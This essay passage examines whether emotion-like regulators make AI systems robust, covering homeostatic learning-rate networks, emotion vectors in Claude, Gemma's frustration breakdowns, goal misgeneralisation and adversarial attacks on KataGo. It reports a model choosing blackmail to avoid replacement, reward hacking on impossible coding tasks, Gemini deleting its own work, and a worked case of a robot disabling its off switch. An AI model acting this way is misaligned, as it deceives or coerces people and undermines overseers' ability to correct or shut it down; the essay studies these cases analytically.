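In *Need is All You Need*, Kingson Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested whether a need makes a network more adaptable. Their network had to recognise handwritten digits or, in a second version, items of clothing. From time to time the researchers swapped the labels of two categories. For example, an image of a 0 now counted as a 9, and vice versa. The network then had to unlearn both old labels.

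What the network "needs" is a good learning rate, and the digits affect it. Digits from five to nine can raise the rate, and digits from zero to four can lower it. After every 100 images, the network does the following:

1. It classifies the current digit. If the digit looks like an 8, the rate could rise from, say, 0.0050 to 0.0055.
2. It tests a copy of itself on the last 100 images at the new rate, and another copy at the old rate.
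3. It adopts the new rate if that copy classified more of the images correctly.

The researchers compared this network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, running each 20 times. When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 label swaps per pass through the training images. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also had the best average when calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, though it was slow to lower its learning rate once the frequent swaps ended.

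This experiment was tiny by current standards, with about 68,000 connections in the network and the same images used over and over. It also lacked the most important comparison, which is with methods such as Adam that engineers have long used to adjust the size of each correction automatically. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test against any of these methods. They argue that Adam relies on a record of past corrections, which would be out of date after each swap. That may be right, but it would need to be tested.

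An even simpler comparison would remove the digits' effect and let the network try both a higher and a lower rate every time. This version would have no need and nothing at risk, but it would probably do at least as well because it could always move in the better direction. In the paper's pseudocode, a network that misreads a digit still gets the change in rate it predicted, so the mistake doesn't harm it in the way the argument about vulnerability requires. As with Dörner and Starker's Psi, the experiment supports adapting to circumstances but doesn't show that a need is the best way to do it.

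Later work also uses self-regulation, but in different ways. *Reward Bases*, a model of how the brain learns about several types of reward, includes a version in which a greater bodily need directly speeds up learning. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) builds on research into how nerve cells keep their own activity within bounds, and combines regulation over several time scales. A similar approach might help with the slow recovery after storms, if one regulator raised the learning rate quickly and another brought it back down.

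### Drivers' pulses as a reward

Another way to give a machine the benefit of fear is to train it on people's physical reactions to danger. When someone is frightened, the body diverts blood from the fingers, and the pulse there weakens. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four experienced drivers each steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while wearing a pulse sensor on one finger. They then trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale of 0 to 1, from the view ahead. The predicted pulse weakened near walls and in tight turns, before any collision.

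The researchers added this prediction to the reward of a program that was learning to drive:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse.

If λ is 0.25, driving fast beside a wall, with a task reward of 0.9 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, gives a combined reward of 0.375. Driving more slowly in the open, with a task reward of 0.6 and a predicted pulse of 0.8, gives 0.75.

The program practised three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. Over ten runs at each setting, combining the task reward with the pulse reward produced faster learning than the task reward alone, and the car became cautious about collisions sooner. With the pulse reward alone, the car avoided crashes by hardly moving. In the speed task, the car went longest between crashes when training started with the pulse reward and gradually phased it out.

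When McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a non-emotional substitute, a reward for keeping away from walls, the car did worse. They think the drivers' pulses also reflected other dangers, such as turning too fast. A formula that included speed and steering might have closed the gap. But the pulse reward doesn't require anyone to write such a formula, which is an advantage when people can sense a danger more easily than they can define it.

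The car learned from a record of what had alarmed people, much as a language model learns from what people have written, but was never itself in a state of fear. McDuff and Kapoor say that they weren't trying to model biological processes. The record came from only four drivers. The main results used data from the driver for whom the network's predictions were least accurate, though the others' data gave similar results. A network trained in one maze might also fail to predict alarm at a patch of black ice.

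### Three stronger claims

These experiments add a signal to a program that could run without it, whereas Pessoa wants emotion built into every component. Quoted in Deric Bownds' MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017), Pessoa says that emotion does more than boost certain sights or plans, and that in the brain it is bound up with perception, thought and action.

Conscious Entities found Pessoa's examples unconvincing. One is a robot on Mars that has to plan a new route and choose between priorities, which ordinary planning software can do. Another is a car that breaks down in the desert. Pessoa suggests that urgency would lead a person to look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. But a planner could choose the quick fix without feeling any urgency if it had estimates that the water would last six hours and the proper repair would take ten.

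Pessoa's proposal is also hard to test. Scheutz's procedure compares agents with and without the components that support an emotion, but a fully merged design has no such components to remove. The brain may mix emotion with everything else because of how it evolved, which wouldn't mean that a machine has to be built that way.

Gros argues that a universal intelligence, unlike a chess program with its single task, must decide what to do all day with limited information, time and computing power. He calls this the motivational problem. In his account, emotions solve it for people by setting temporary goals. For example, you normally play chess to win, but against your small daughter you may try to lose without her noticing. Anger sets the goal of removing whatever caused it. Gros doubts that any machine could instead calculate what best serves a single lifelong goal, because the calculation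 would be too hard. He concludes that emotional control may be necessary for any universal intelligence.

Gros's premise is sound, but it only rules out exact calculation. Emotions are one way to approximate the answer, and a machine could use others, such as heuristics or learned estimates of value. Gros also assumed that general ability and self-chosen goals would arrive together. Language models now handle many kinds of problems, but people still give them most of their tasks, and Gros granted that this arrangement suits most practical uses. The agents in Vending-Bench did choose their own daily tasks, though researchers set the one long-term goal those tasks served. The agents may have internal states that help them choose, but nobody designed a system of emotional control for that purpose.

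The third claim is that a machine should care what happens to it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that AI researchers define intelligence as achieving goals without asking whose goals they are. They want machines to have their own goal of self-preservation. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they imagine robots made of soft materials with sensors that can detect a cut in the "skin" and start a repair. They expect a robot concerned for its survival to find creative solutions that nobody programmed.

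This might well help a robot that has to work for years without maintenance. It is less clear how this would help with a problem that doesn't affect the robot's survival, such as proving a theorem or finding an error in somebody's accounts. People solve such problems partly because they want food, status or approval, but a machine can work on them because someone asked it to.

### Affect in name only

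In *Genes, affect, and reason*, the philosopher Henry Moss (2016) argues that all of these machines would have "affect in name only". Robot designers have described artificial disgust as the rejection of an unwanted stimulus, but human disgust involves nausea and gagging, and evolved to keep people from eating toxins. Moss connects anger and jealousy with losing status and therefore mates. A robot has none of this background because it has no genes, living body or childhood.

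He also questions whether living things' values are based on survival. Female salmon exhaust themselves to death in order to breed, and some male spiders let their mates eat them. If he is right, a robot that protects its battery reproduces only a small part of what drives an animal.

Moss thinks the difference would show in behaviour. He imagines a robot that watches children in a playground and calls out to a child to stop running. A mother would weigh the risk of a fall against the fun and the exercise, and she could do the same for a whole crowd of children. Moss expects the number of possibilities to overwhelm a robot. But this difficulty is a version of the frame problem, and language models have learned much about what matters to people without sharing their biology.

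Moss's objection weakens the case for emotion-like regulators less than it may seem to. The designers he criticises reply that artificial emotions need only be useful, and a regulator can be useful whatever it is called. Moss expects robots to have general intelligence and expertise that people will use, and denies only that their intelligence will be like ours. If real affect requires genes and a body, and robots can be generally intelligent without them, then general intelligence doesn't require real affect.

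The evidence for a program has to come from its own results. Calling a learning rate a need, or a variance noradrenaline, tempts people to treat everything we know about hungry animals and frightened people as evidence for the program too.

### Self-maintenance and the off switch

A machine with a strong drive to maintain itself may resist being switched off. Keramati and Gutkin's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a robot treats being switched off as a state 5 units below its energy set point. With the same values of *n* and *m* as before, shutdown raises its drive from 0 to √(5⁴) = 25, a reward of −25. If disabling the switch lowers its reward by 1 unit, doing so increases its expected reward whenever the chance of shutdown is above 4 per cent.

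The designer could instead count being off as zero deviation. But a working robot will always be a little too hot or low on charge, so it would then minimize its total deviation by switching itself off at once. In either case, making the robot indifferent to its off switch takes deliberate design.

Man and Damasio's article cites *The basic AI drives* (2008), in which Steve Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve much when off. A built-in survival drive would make this worse by giving the agent a permanent reason to stay on, whereas a reason that comes only from a task ends when the task is finished or cancelled.

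Man and Damasio are aware of the danger of optimising robots for self-preservation, and ask in the 2022 paper, "what could possibly go wrong?" They propose giving the robots empathy as well, so that the robots would share the feelings of others and behave ethically. Science News suggests this may be a bit optimistic. Empathy wouldn't necessarily make a robot accept being switched off. A robot that cared for a lonely patient might resist because it could tell the patient would miss it. And if Moss is right that robots can't truly empathise, they would still have the survival drive without the safeguard.

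An alternative is to rank the drives. In Isaac Asimov's stories, which Science News mentions, robots must protect themselves only when this doesn't conflict with protecting or obeying people. Such a ranking is easy to state, but a learning system might not apply it reliably in situations its training didn't cover.

The risk also depends on what a need can control. The digit network can respond to its need only by changing its own learning rate. Lee and colleagues' learner speeds up its learning when its copies disagree, which gives it no incentive to keep itself running. A designer can therefore make a system adapt to a changing world without giving it a drive to survive.

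## Emotion-like states in language models

Designers built the artificial needs and signals described so far. Language models have acquired something like emotions without anyone planning it, because they learn from text that people wrote.

### Why a text predictor learns about emotion

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by people, and what people write depends partly on what they feel. If an email begins "This is the third time I have contacted you", a demand for a refund is more likely to follow than a compliment. A model could memorise thousands of such complaints separately, but an internal signal for annoyance would also help it predict new ones.

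Even simple networks can learn signals of this kind. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, mentions a 2017 network trained only to predict the next byte of text, roughly one letter. A single unit in the network learned to track whether the writing was positive or negative, and it influenced what the network wrote.

In post-training, developers teach the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They can't specify what the character should do in every situation, so the model may draw on what it has learned about people to handle the rest. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

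A language model can use the same internal signals to predict what a frightened character will do and to produce the assistant's own answers. It has no built-in partition between the two, unlike the hostage negotiator's program, which kept its model of the gunman's panic separate from its own decisions.

### How researchers found the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They worked as follows:

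1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each token. They averaged these from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
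4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.
5. They removed patterns that also appear when the model reads emotionally neutral text.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers and there were three emotions, with averages of (5, 2) for fear, (1, 2) for calm and (3, 5) for joy. The overall average is (3, 3), so the fear vector is (5, 2) − (3, 3) = (2, −1). To measure fear in a new text, the researchers check how far the model's activity extends in that direction. To steer the model, they push its activity in that direction:

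new activity = old activity + strength × typical size of the activity × vector scaled to length 1.

A negative strength pushes the model away from the emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great, had taken some Tylenol and were no longer in pain, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, but only in the later stages of the model's processing. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the model wasn't just copying the user's mood. It had combined the dose with the rest of the message and detected a danger, which is close to what psychologists call an appraisal.

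The vectors also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector and lower if they activated the "hostile" vector.

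When the researchers steered the model towards "blissful" while it read an activity, that activity's score rose by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering.

These states don't last in the same way as human moods. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief and may return to representing the assistant's state when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that stored the assistant's emotion. An emotion can still persist through the text, because the model can draw on earlier parts of the conversation.

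The basic structure doesn't depend on assistant training. Hollowell repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had only been pretrained. Gemma's vectors, like Claude's, differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was, and this correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Claude wrote the stories, so the test shows that Gemma can represent emotions as Claude writes about them. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two smaller models, though at different depths in each.

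### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's researchers then studied cases in which the model behaved badly. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex reads that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time. In one run, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. The vector returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary email.

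Steering gave evidence that this vector helped cause the blackmail. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72 per cent, while steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail. This suggests some emotion-like states restrain the model, much as Damasio thinks bad somatic markers restrain people. Reducing the vector also goes a small way towards reproducing Elliot's injury in a machine, although the experiment tested the model's conduct and not its ability to learn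 from losses.

The second case is more relevant to problem solving. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first program was correct but too slow. The model then identified a mathematical property, shared by all the test lists, that allowed a shortcut.

For example, if every test list were evenly spaced, a program could average the first and last numbers and multiply by the length of the list. For 2, 4, 6 and 8 this gives the correct sum, 20, but for 2, 4 and 9 it gives 16.5 instead of 15. The program passes the tests but fails on ordinary lists, so this kind of reward hacking also produces brittle software.

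The "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Anthropic also describes a long programming session in which the vector became active when the model detected that it was using up its token budget.

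The vector behaved much like the failure signal N in Scheutz's robot, correctly indicating that the task was going badly. The sensible response was to tell the user that nothing could meet the requirements, but the model was more likely to cheat. A signal of hopelessness therefore makes a system robust only if the system also responds to it well.

The model's wording did not reliably reflect its internal state. Reducing "calm" made the model cheat more often, with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical.

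A large enough push in any direction might disturb a model, so these experiments need comparisons with pushes unrelated to emotion. The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" are some evidence that the vectors do more than disturb the model. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter comparison in two small Qwen models that classified tweets as positive or negative. Removing the part of the activity that lay along eight emotion vectors lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing an equally large random part. With film reviews, the differences were about half a point and could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a mechanism unique to emotion, since the vectors may share general information about whether something is good or bad. Their task was also much simpler than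 Anthropic's tasks.

### Breakdowns in Gemini and Gemma

In mid-2025, users of Google's Gemini began posting examples of the model giving up on programming tasks. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes one response in which Gemini wrote "I quit" and said it was incapable of solving the problem and was deleting the entire project. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*, Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer describes another case in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug, called itself a disgrace to all possible and impossible universes, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

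Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was not having that bad a day. According to Windows Central, Google DeepMind said the bug affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini's traffic. The repetition looks like an ordinary loop, and models also loop without emotional language. But a looping bug alone doesn't explain why a model would delete its work, as a person who had written such messages might.

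In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) deliberately produced similar breakdowns. They gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer, often just by asking the model to try again. Another language model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high.

With eight turns of this, more than 70 per cent of runs with Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, showed high frustration. The figure was below 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses were incoherent. Under the same treatment, Claude wrote little more than "ugh" and "argh".

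Human writing can't be the whole explanation, because all these models learned from it. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training by having each model continue the same partly written answers. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the opening was neutral, 6 per cent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 per cent before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

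Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly, since 10.5 per cent of its responses still showed high frustration even with reassuring messages throughout. Training it to imitate 650 calm responses didn't work. Direct preference optimisation shows a model two answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely. One round of this training, on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to number puzzles, cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The effect extended to factual questions and matters of opinion, which the training hadn't covered.

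The calmer Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning and emotional understanding, so its distress wasn't needed for them. But nobody keeps rejecting the model's answers in those tests, so they are weak evidence about whether distress affects when it gives up. A better test would mix hard but solvable puzzles with impossible ones, and check whether the calmer model persists with the solvable ones and abandons the impossible ones.

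The training also prevented breakdowns better than it ended them. When the researchers had the calmer model continue an extremely distressed response from partway through, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The earlier, pretrained Gemma did about the same, and none of the models recovered reliably. This fits the idea that an emotion can persist through the text, because each despairing sentence makes the model more likely to predict another. Starting a new conversation might therefore work better than asking the model to calm down, much as restarts free other programs from bad early choices.

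### Emotions that improve performance

If some vectors make a model worse, others might make it better. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the small model Qwen3-8B from −10 to +10 on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (helpless to in control). Sadness has low valence and usually low arousal.

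Performance usually peaked at a moderate setting and fell towards the extremes. These were some of the best settings:

| Task | Setting | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, programming and mathematics | Arousal +3 | 4.7% more successes |
| Resisting harmful requests | Valence −3 | 52.7% lower risk of unsafe output |
| Resisting harmful requests | Dominance +6 | 68.3% better safety |
| Multi-step agent tasks | Dominance +3 | 28.0% more successes |
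| Multi-step agent tasks | Arousal +3 | 16.7% more successes |
| Multi-step agent tasks | Valence −3 | 16.0% more successes |

These changes are relative, so a 28 per cent improvement would raise an agent's success rate from 25 per cent in the neutral state to 32 per cent. As a check, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal features they had linked to emotion with random ones. Performance then varied 71 per cent less across the settings, so the emotion-related features affected it more than random ones did. But choosing the best of many settings exaggerates the benefit, and high dominance improved safety partly by making the model reply that it couldn't answer.

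Slightly negative valence helped with safety and agent tasks, while positive valence helped with easier reasoning. A fixed cheerful or gloomy disposition would therefore help on some problems and hurt on others.

Another steering study used more repetitions and found smaller benefits. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) tested a small model made by their security company on 171 parts of practice security puzzles. Steering it towards "calm" seemed to raise its score by 6.4 percentage points in a single run, but by only 2.1 points over ten runs. The ten-run gain for "desperate" was about the same, and chance could explain either. Steering towards a mixture of pride, defiance and contempt lowered the score by 2.7 points.

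Steering the model strongly away from "calm" at one layer did far more harm, cutting the share of puzzle parts it solved by 71 per cent, from about 16 per cent to less than 5. The model may need something like composure to work, or the steering may have damaged other information that the model represents in the same direction.

The steering didn't help the model stop repeating failed commands. The model repeated a failed command word for word 11.7 per cent of the time without steering, and between 11.5 and 15.0 per cent of the time with it, depending on the emotion. A person who was calm, or desperate enough to try anything, might repeat failed commands less often.

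The best result came from changing the emotion during the work. Before each response, a quick classifier used the recent text to select "desperate" for code-breaking puzzles, "serene" for working out how a program operates, and "calm" for everything else. This added 4.2 points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 6.1), though the advantage over constant calm was too small to be certain. The selection depended on the type of puzzle, not on how well the model was doing, so an ordinary control mechanism was selecting emotion vectors much as it might select other settings.

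The "desperate" vector encouraged cheating in the Anthropic experiment but may have helped slightly here. One possible reason is that the impossible programming tasks had a shortcut that passed the tests, whereas the security puzzles required an exact answer, so trying anything could succeed only by finding a real solution.

Emotional language in a prompt has weaker effects than steering. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy usually changed very little, even when the emotion was stronger. Choosing the emotion separately for each question gave more reliable gains. However, six unemotional sentences might also have changed a few answers each, and a program could have learned to choose among them.

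### Whether these states are emotions

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Anthropic found emotions. They argue that an emotion involves interpreting a situation in light of what matters to someone, and that it reorganises how that person thinks and acts. They accept that Claude interprets situations in a similar way, but they think the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts, the kind anyone might use to understand a novel.

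One of Goldenberg and Gross's reasons is that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain. Fear of an exam and fear of a snake can involve different patterns of activity, so a single, reliable "afraid" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotion. This is weak evidence against emotion in a machine, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories and would look consistent even if the activity varied a lot from one story to the next. Goldenberg and Gross also say that an emotion doesn't need a particular physical form. A frightened crowd can focus on a threat and decide more quickly even though no single brain contains the crowd's fear.

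Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganisation is stronger. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. They think the "desperate" vector affects the output in the same way as any other piece of context. They would be persuaded by evidence that such states change a model's attention, its processing speed, and the type and likelihood of its responses, and that the changes last and involve several systems.

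An emotion-like state could change what a language model attends to and how long it reasons, even though the network's structure is fixed. The network performs the same kinds of calculation for every token, but its attention weights depend on what it is reading, and it can reason for a few words or for thousands before it acts. An experimenter could steer a model with a vector for "afraid" while it read a long report, then measure whether it gave more attention to the dangers and less to everything else. Counting the words it wrote before deciding would test speed. Repeating the measurements with random vectors of equal strength would show whether the "afraid" vector was responsible for any changes.

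Some existing results bear on these tests. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave emotional words in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other words while it wrote a reply. Even a calm reader might attend more to emotional words, so this doesn't show that an emotional state narrowed the model's attention. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, mild excitement made the agent revise its plans 46 per cent less often, which looks like a change in how it makes decisions. But the researchers held the emotion in place throughout, so the result doesn't show that the model would sustain it on its own.

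The evidence on motivation is better. Steering changed which activities Claude preferred and whether it resorted to blackmail or cheating. We usually recognise a change in an agent's priorities by a change in what it chooses, though Goldenberg and Gross could say that steering changed only Claude's output. Gemma's growing frustration over eight turns suggests that such a state can last for an episode.

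Claude's "desperate" state seems to meet every part of the definition of emotion used here except a change in attention, which remains untested. It is still an emotion-like regulator, because it rises with failure and changes what the model does next. None of the experiments show whether the model feels anything.

### Whether the flaws come with the emotions

One objection to emotional machines is that they would inherit human weaknesses as well as strengths. The desperate cheating, the angry exposure of the affair, and Gemini's deletion of its own work support this objection. Nobody asked for these responses, and they resemble what people in stories do under pressure. In some versions of the gambling task, anger also made agents less sensitive to penalties.

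More reasoning may not correct the problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning can make models more vulnerable to emotional steering, because they use it to justify the emotion they have been given. People do this too, as when someone already angry with a colleague searches old emails for evidence.

But learning about emotions doesn't automatically produce the flaws. Qwen and OLMo also represent human distress well enough to continue a distressed message, yet post-training made them calmer. Training Gemma on 280 examples removed nearly all of its visible distress without any measured loss of ability, whereas a person's despair would be much harder to remove.

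The same flaws can also have unemotional causes. A reward for passing tests is enough to explain why GLM-5.2 looked up solutions during training. Removing all desperation from such a model might not stop it from cheating. And if reducing "nervous" makes a model more willing to blackmail people, removing all its negative emotions could make some flaws worse.

Trying to remove these states may only hide them. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions could teach it to conceal them. Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma's internal signs of negative emotion had fallen along with its expressed emotion, but they worry that a more capable model could keep an emotion that it no longer expressed. Claude's reasoning stayed composed when desperation led it to cheat, so someone who read only the text could have missed the desperation.

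It may be better to keep the signal and change how the model responds to it. Anthropic suggests teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation, and including more examples of resilience in their training text. It also proposes monitoring the vectors, so that a spike in "desperate" prompts a closer look at what the model is doing. A simple counter could track failed tests, but the vector also rises when a token budget is running out or a deadline is seven minutes away, without anyone having to list those situations in advance.

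## What makes AI systems hold up in unfamiliar situations

Someone can accept that language models contain emotion-like states and still deny that these states make the models robust. On this view, a system copes with unfamiliar situations because its developers trained it on varied data and against deliberate attacks, let it compute for longer on hard problems, had it search among possible answers, and taught it to recognise what it doesn't know. None of these engineering methods explicitly involves emotion, and together they have brought rapid progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. Anyone who thinks emotions are necessary therefore has to identify a kind of failure that more of the same engineering won't fix.

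### Broader data and the coin at the end of the level

A learning program will use anything in its training that predicts reward, including coincidences. If a driving program practises only on freshly painted roads, it may learn to follow bright white lines instead of the road. Adding roads with worn paint, snow or gravel breaks the coincidence, so the program has to learn something that works on all of them. The looping agent that Chen and colleagues retrained in 2026 benefited from similar variety, solving more of its tasks when it also practised on loops from other tasks.

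*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what can happen without such variety. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent earned points only for getting the coin, which was worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

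Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Rewards couldn't correct the problem during training, because the coin was always at the wall, so running for either one earned the same 10 points. If one level in twenty had put the coin somewhere else, an agent that ran for the wall and missed the coin on those levels would have averaged 9.5 points, and training would have started to favour agents that went for the coin.

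The 2021 experiments support this explanation, since the agents missed fewer coins when more of the training levels had randomly placed ones. The variety doesn't have to cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. That agent learned to go for the coin, but the method requires access to the unfamiliar setting before the agent has to perform in it.

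An emotion probably wouldn't have helped the original agent. Disappointment is a reaction to failing to reach a goal, and the agent had learned to reach the wall, which it did. A value function trained on the same levels could easily have the same flaw and score running past the coin as progress.

Language models can also pick up the wrong goal from training that fits more than one. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. The model could still write fluently about other subjects, but on a selected set of unrelated questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave humans. When the training requests said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same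 in both cases, so the difference must have come from the purpose the examples suggested. The parallel with the coin is inexact, because the developers of a real assistant wouldn't want it to write insecure code in the first place.

A more basic limitation of broader data is that it reduces the number of unfamiliar situations a model meets without necessarily making the model better at handling those that remain. Sutskever illustrated this for Patel with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks language models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem there is and then generate more.

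### Adversarial training and the Go programs

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a system fail, add them to its training data, and look for more. Soligo and colleagues did something similar when they provoked breakdowns in Gemma and then trained it to prefer calm responses. This approach protects a system against the failures people have already found and may protect it against similar ones.

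The board game Go has been a hard test of adversarial training. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Each step of the search is called a visit, so more visits mean more computation per move.

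*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It found what they call the cyclic attack:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the last open points next to the ring and captures the whole of it, which usually decides the game.

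The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays near 100% until it is too late to save the ring. The network learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, in which neither side had much reason to build and attack large rings. The error may occur because the network evaluates a large group by combining signs of safety along the chain of stones. In a ring, the chain leads back to where it started, so the network may count the same signs twice.

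More search doesn't reliably correct the estimate. Suppose the ring has ten open points. The attacker needs ten moves to fill them and KataGo replies to each, so the search would have to look about 20 moves ahead. Even with only three plausible moves at each turn, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. To handle so many, the search concentrates on moves that the network rates as promising, and the network doesn't rate defending the ring as promising.

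KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the attack, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers, which beat both the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One attacker, which didn't use a ring, repeatedly got the 2023 network to give away two stones, and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. This attack weakened more than the cyclic one when KataGo searched further. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers beat those defences too. The tests left open whether any defence could withstand an attacker trained specifically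 to beat it.

Sutskever compared emotions to value functions, and KataGo's value estimate is a very good example of one. It is extremely accurate in ordinary games, but it learned from the same games as the rest of the program, so it is wrong in the same unfamiliar positions. A learned fear signal could fail the same way, because nothing in those positions would trigger it. Evolved fear has this weakness too. On islands without predators, some birds lost their fear of large animals, and the first sailors to arrive could walk up and kill them.

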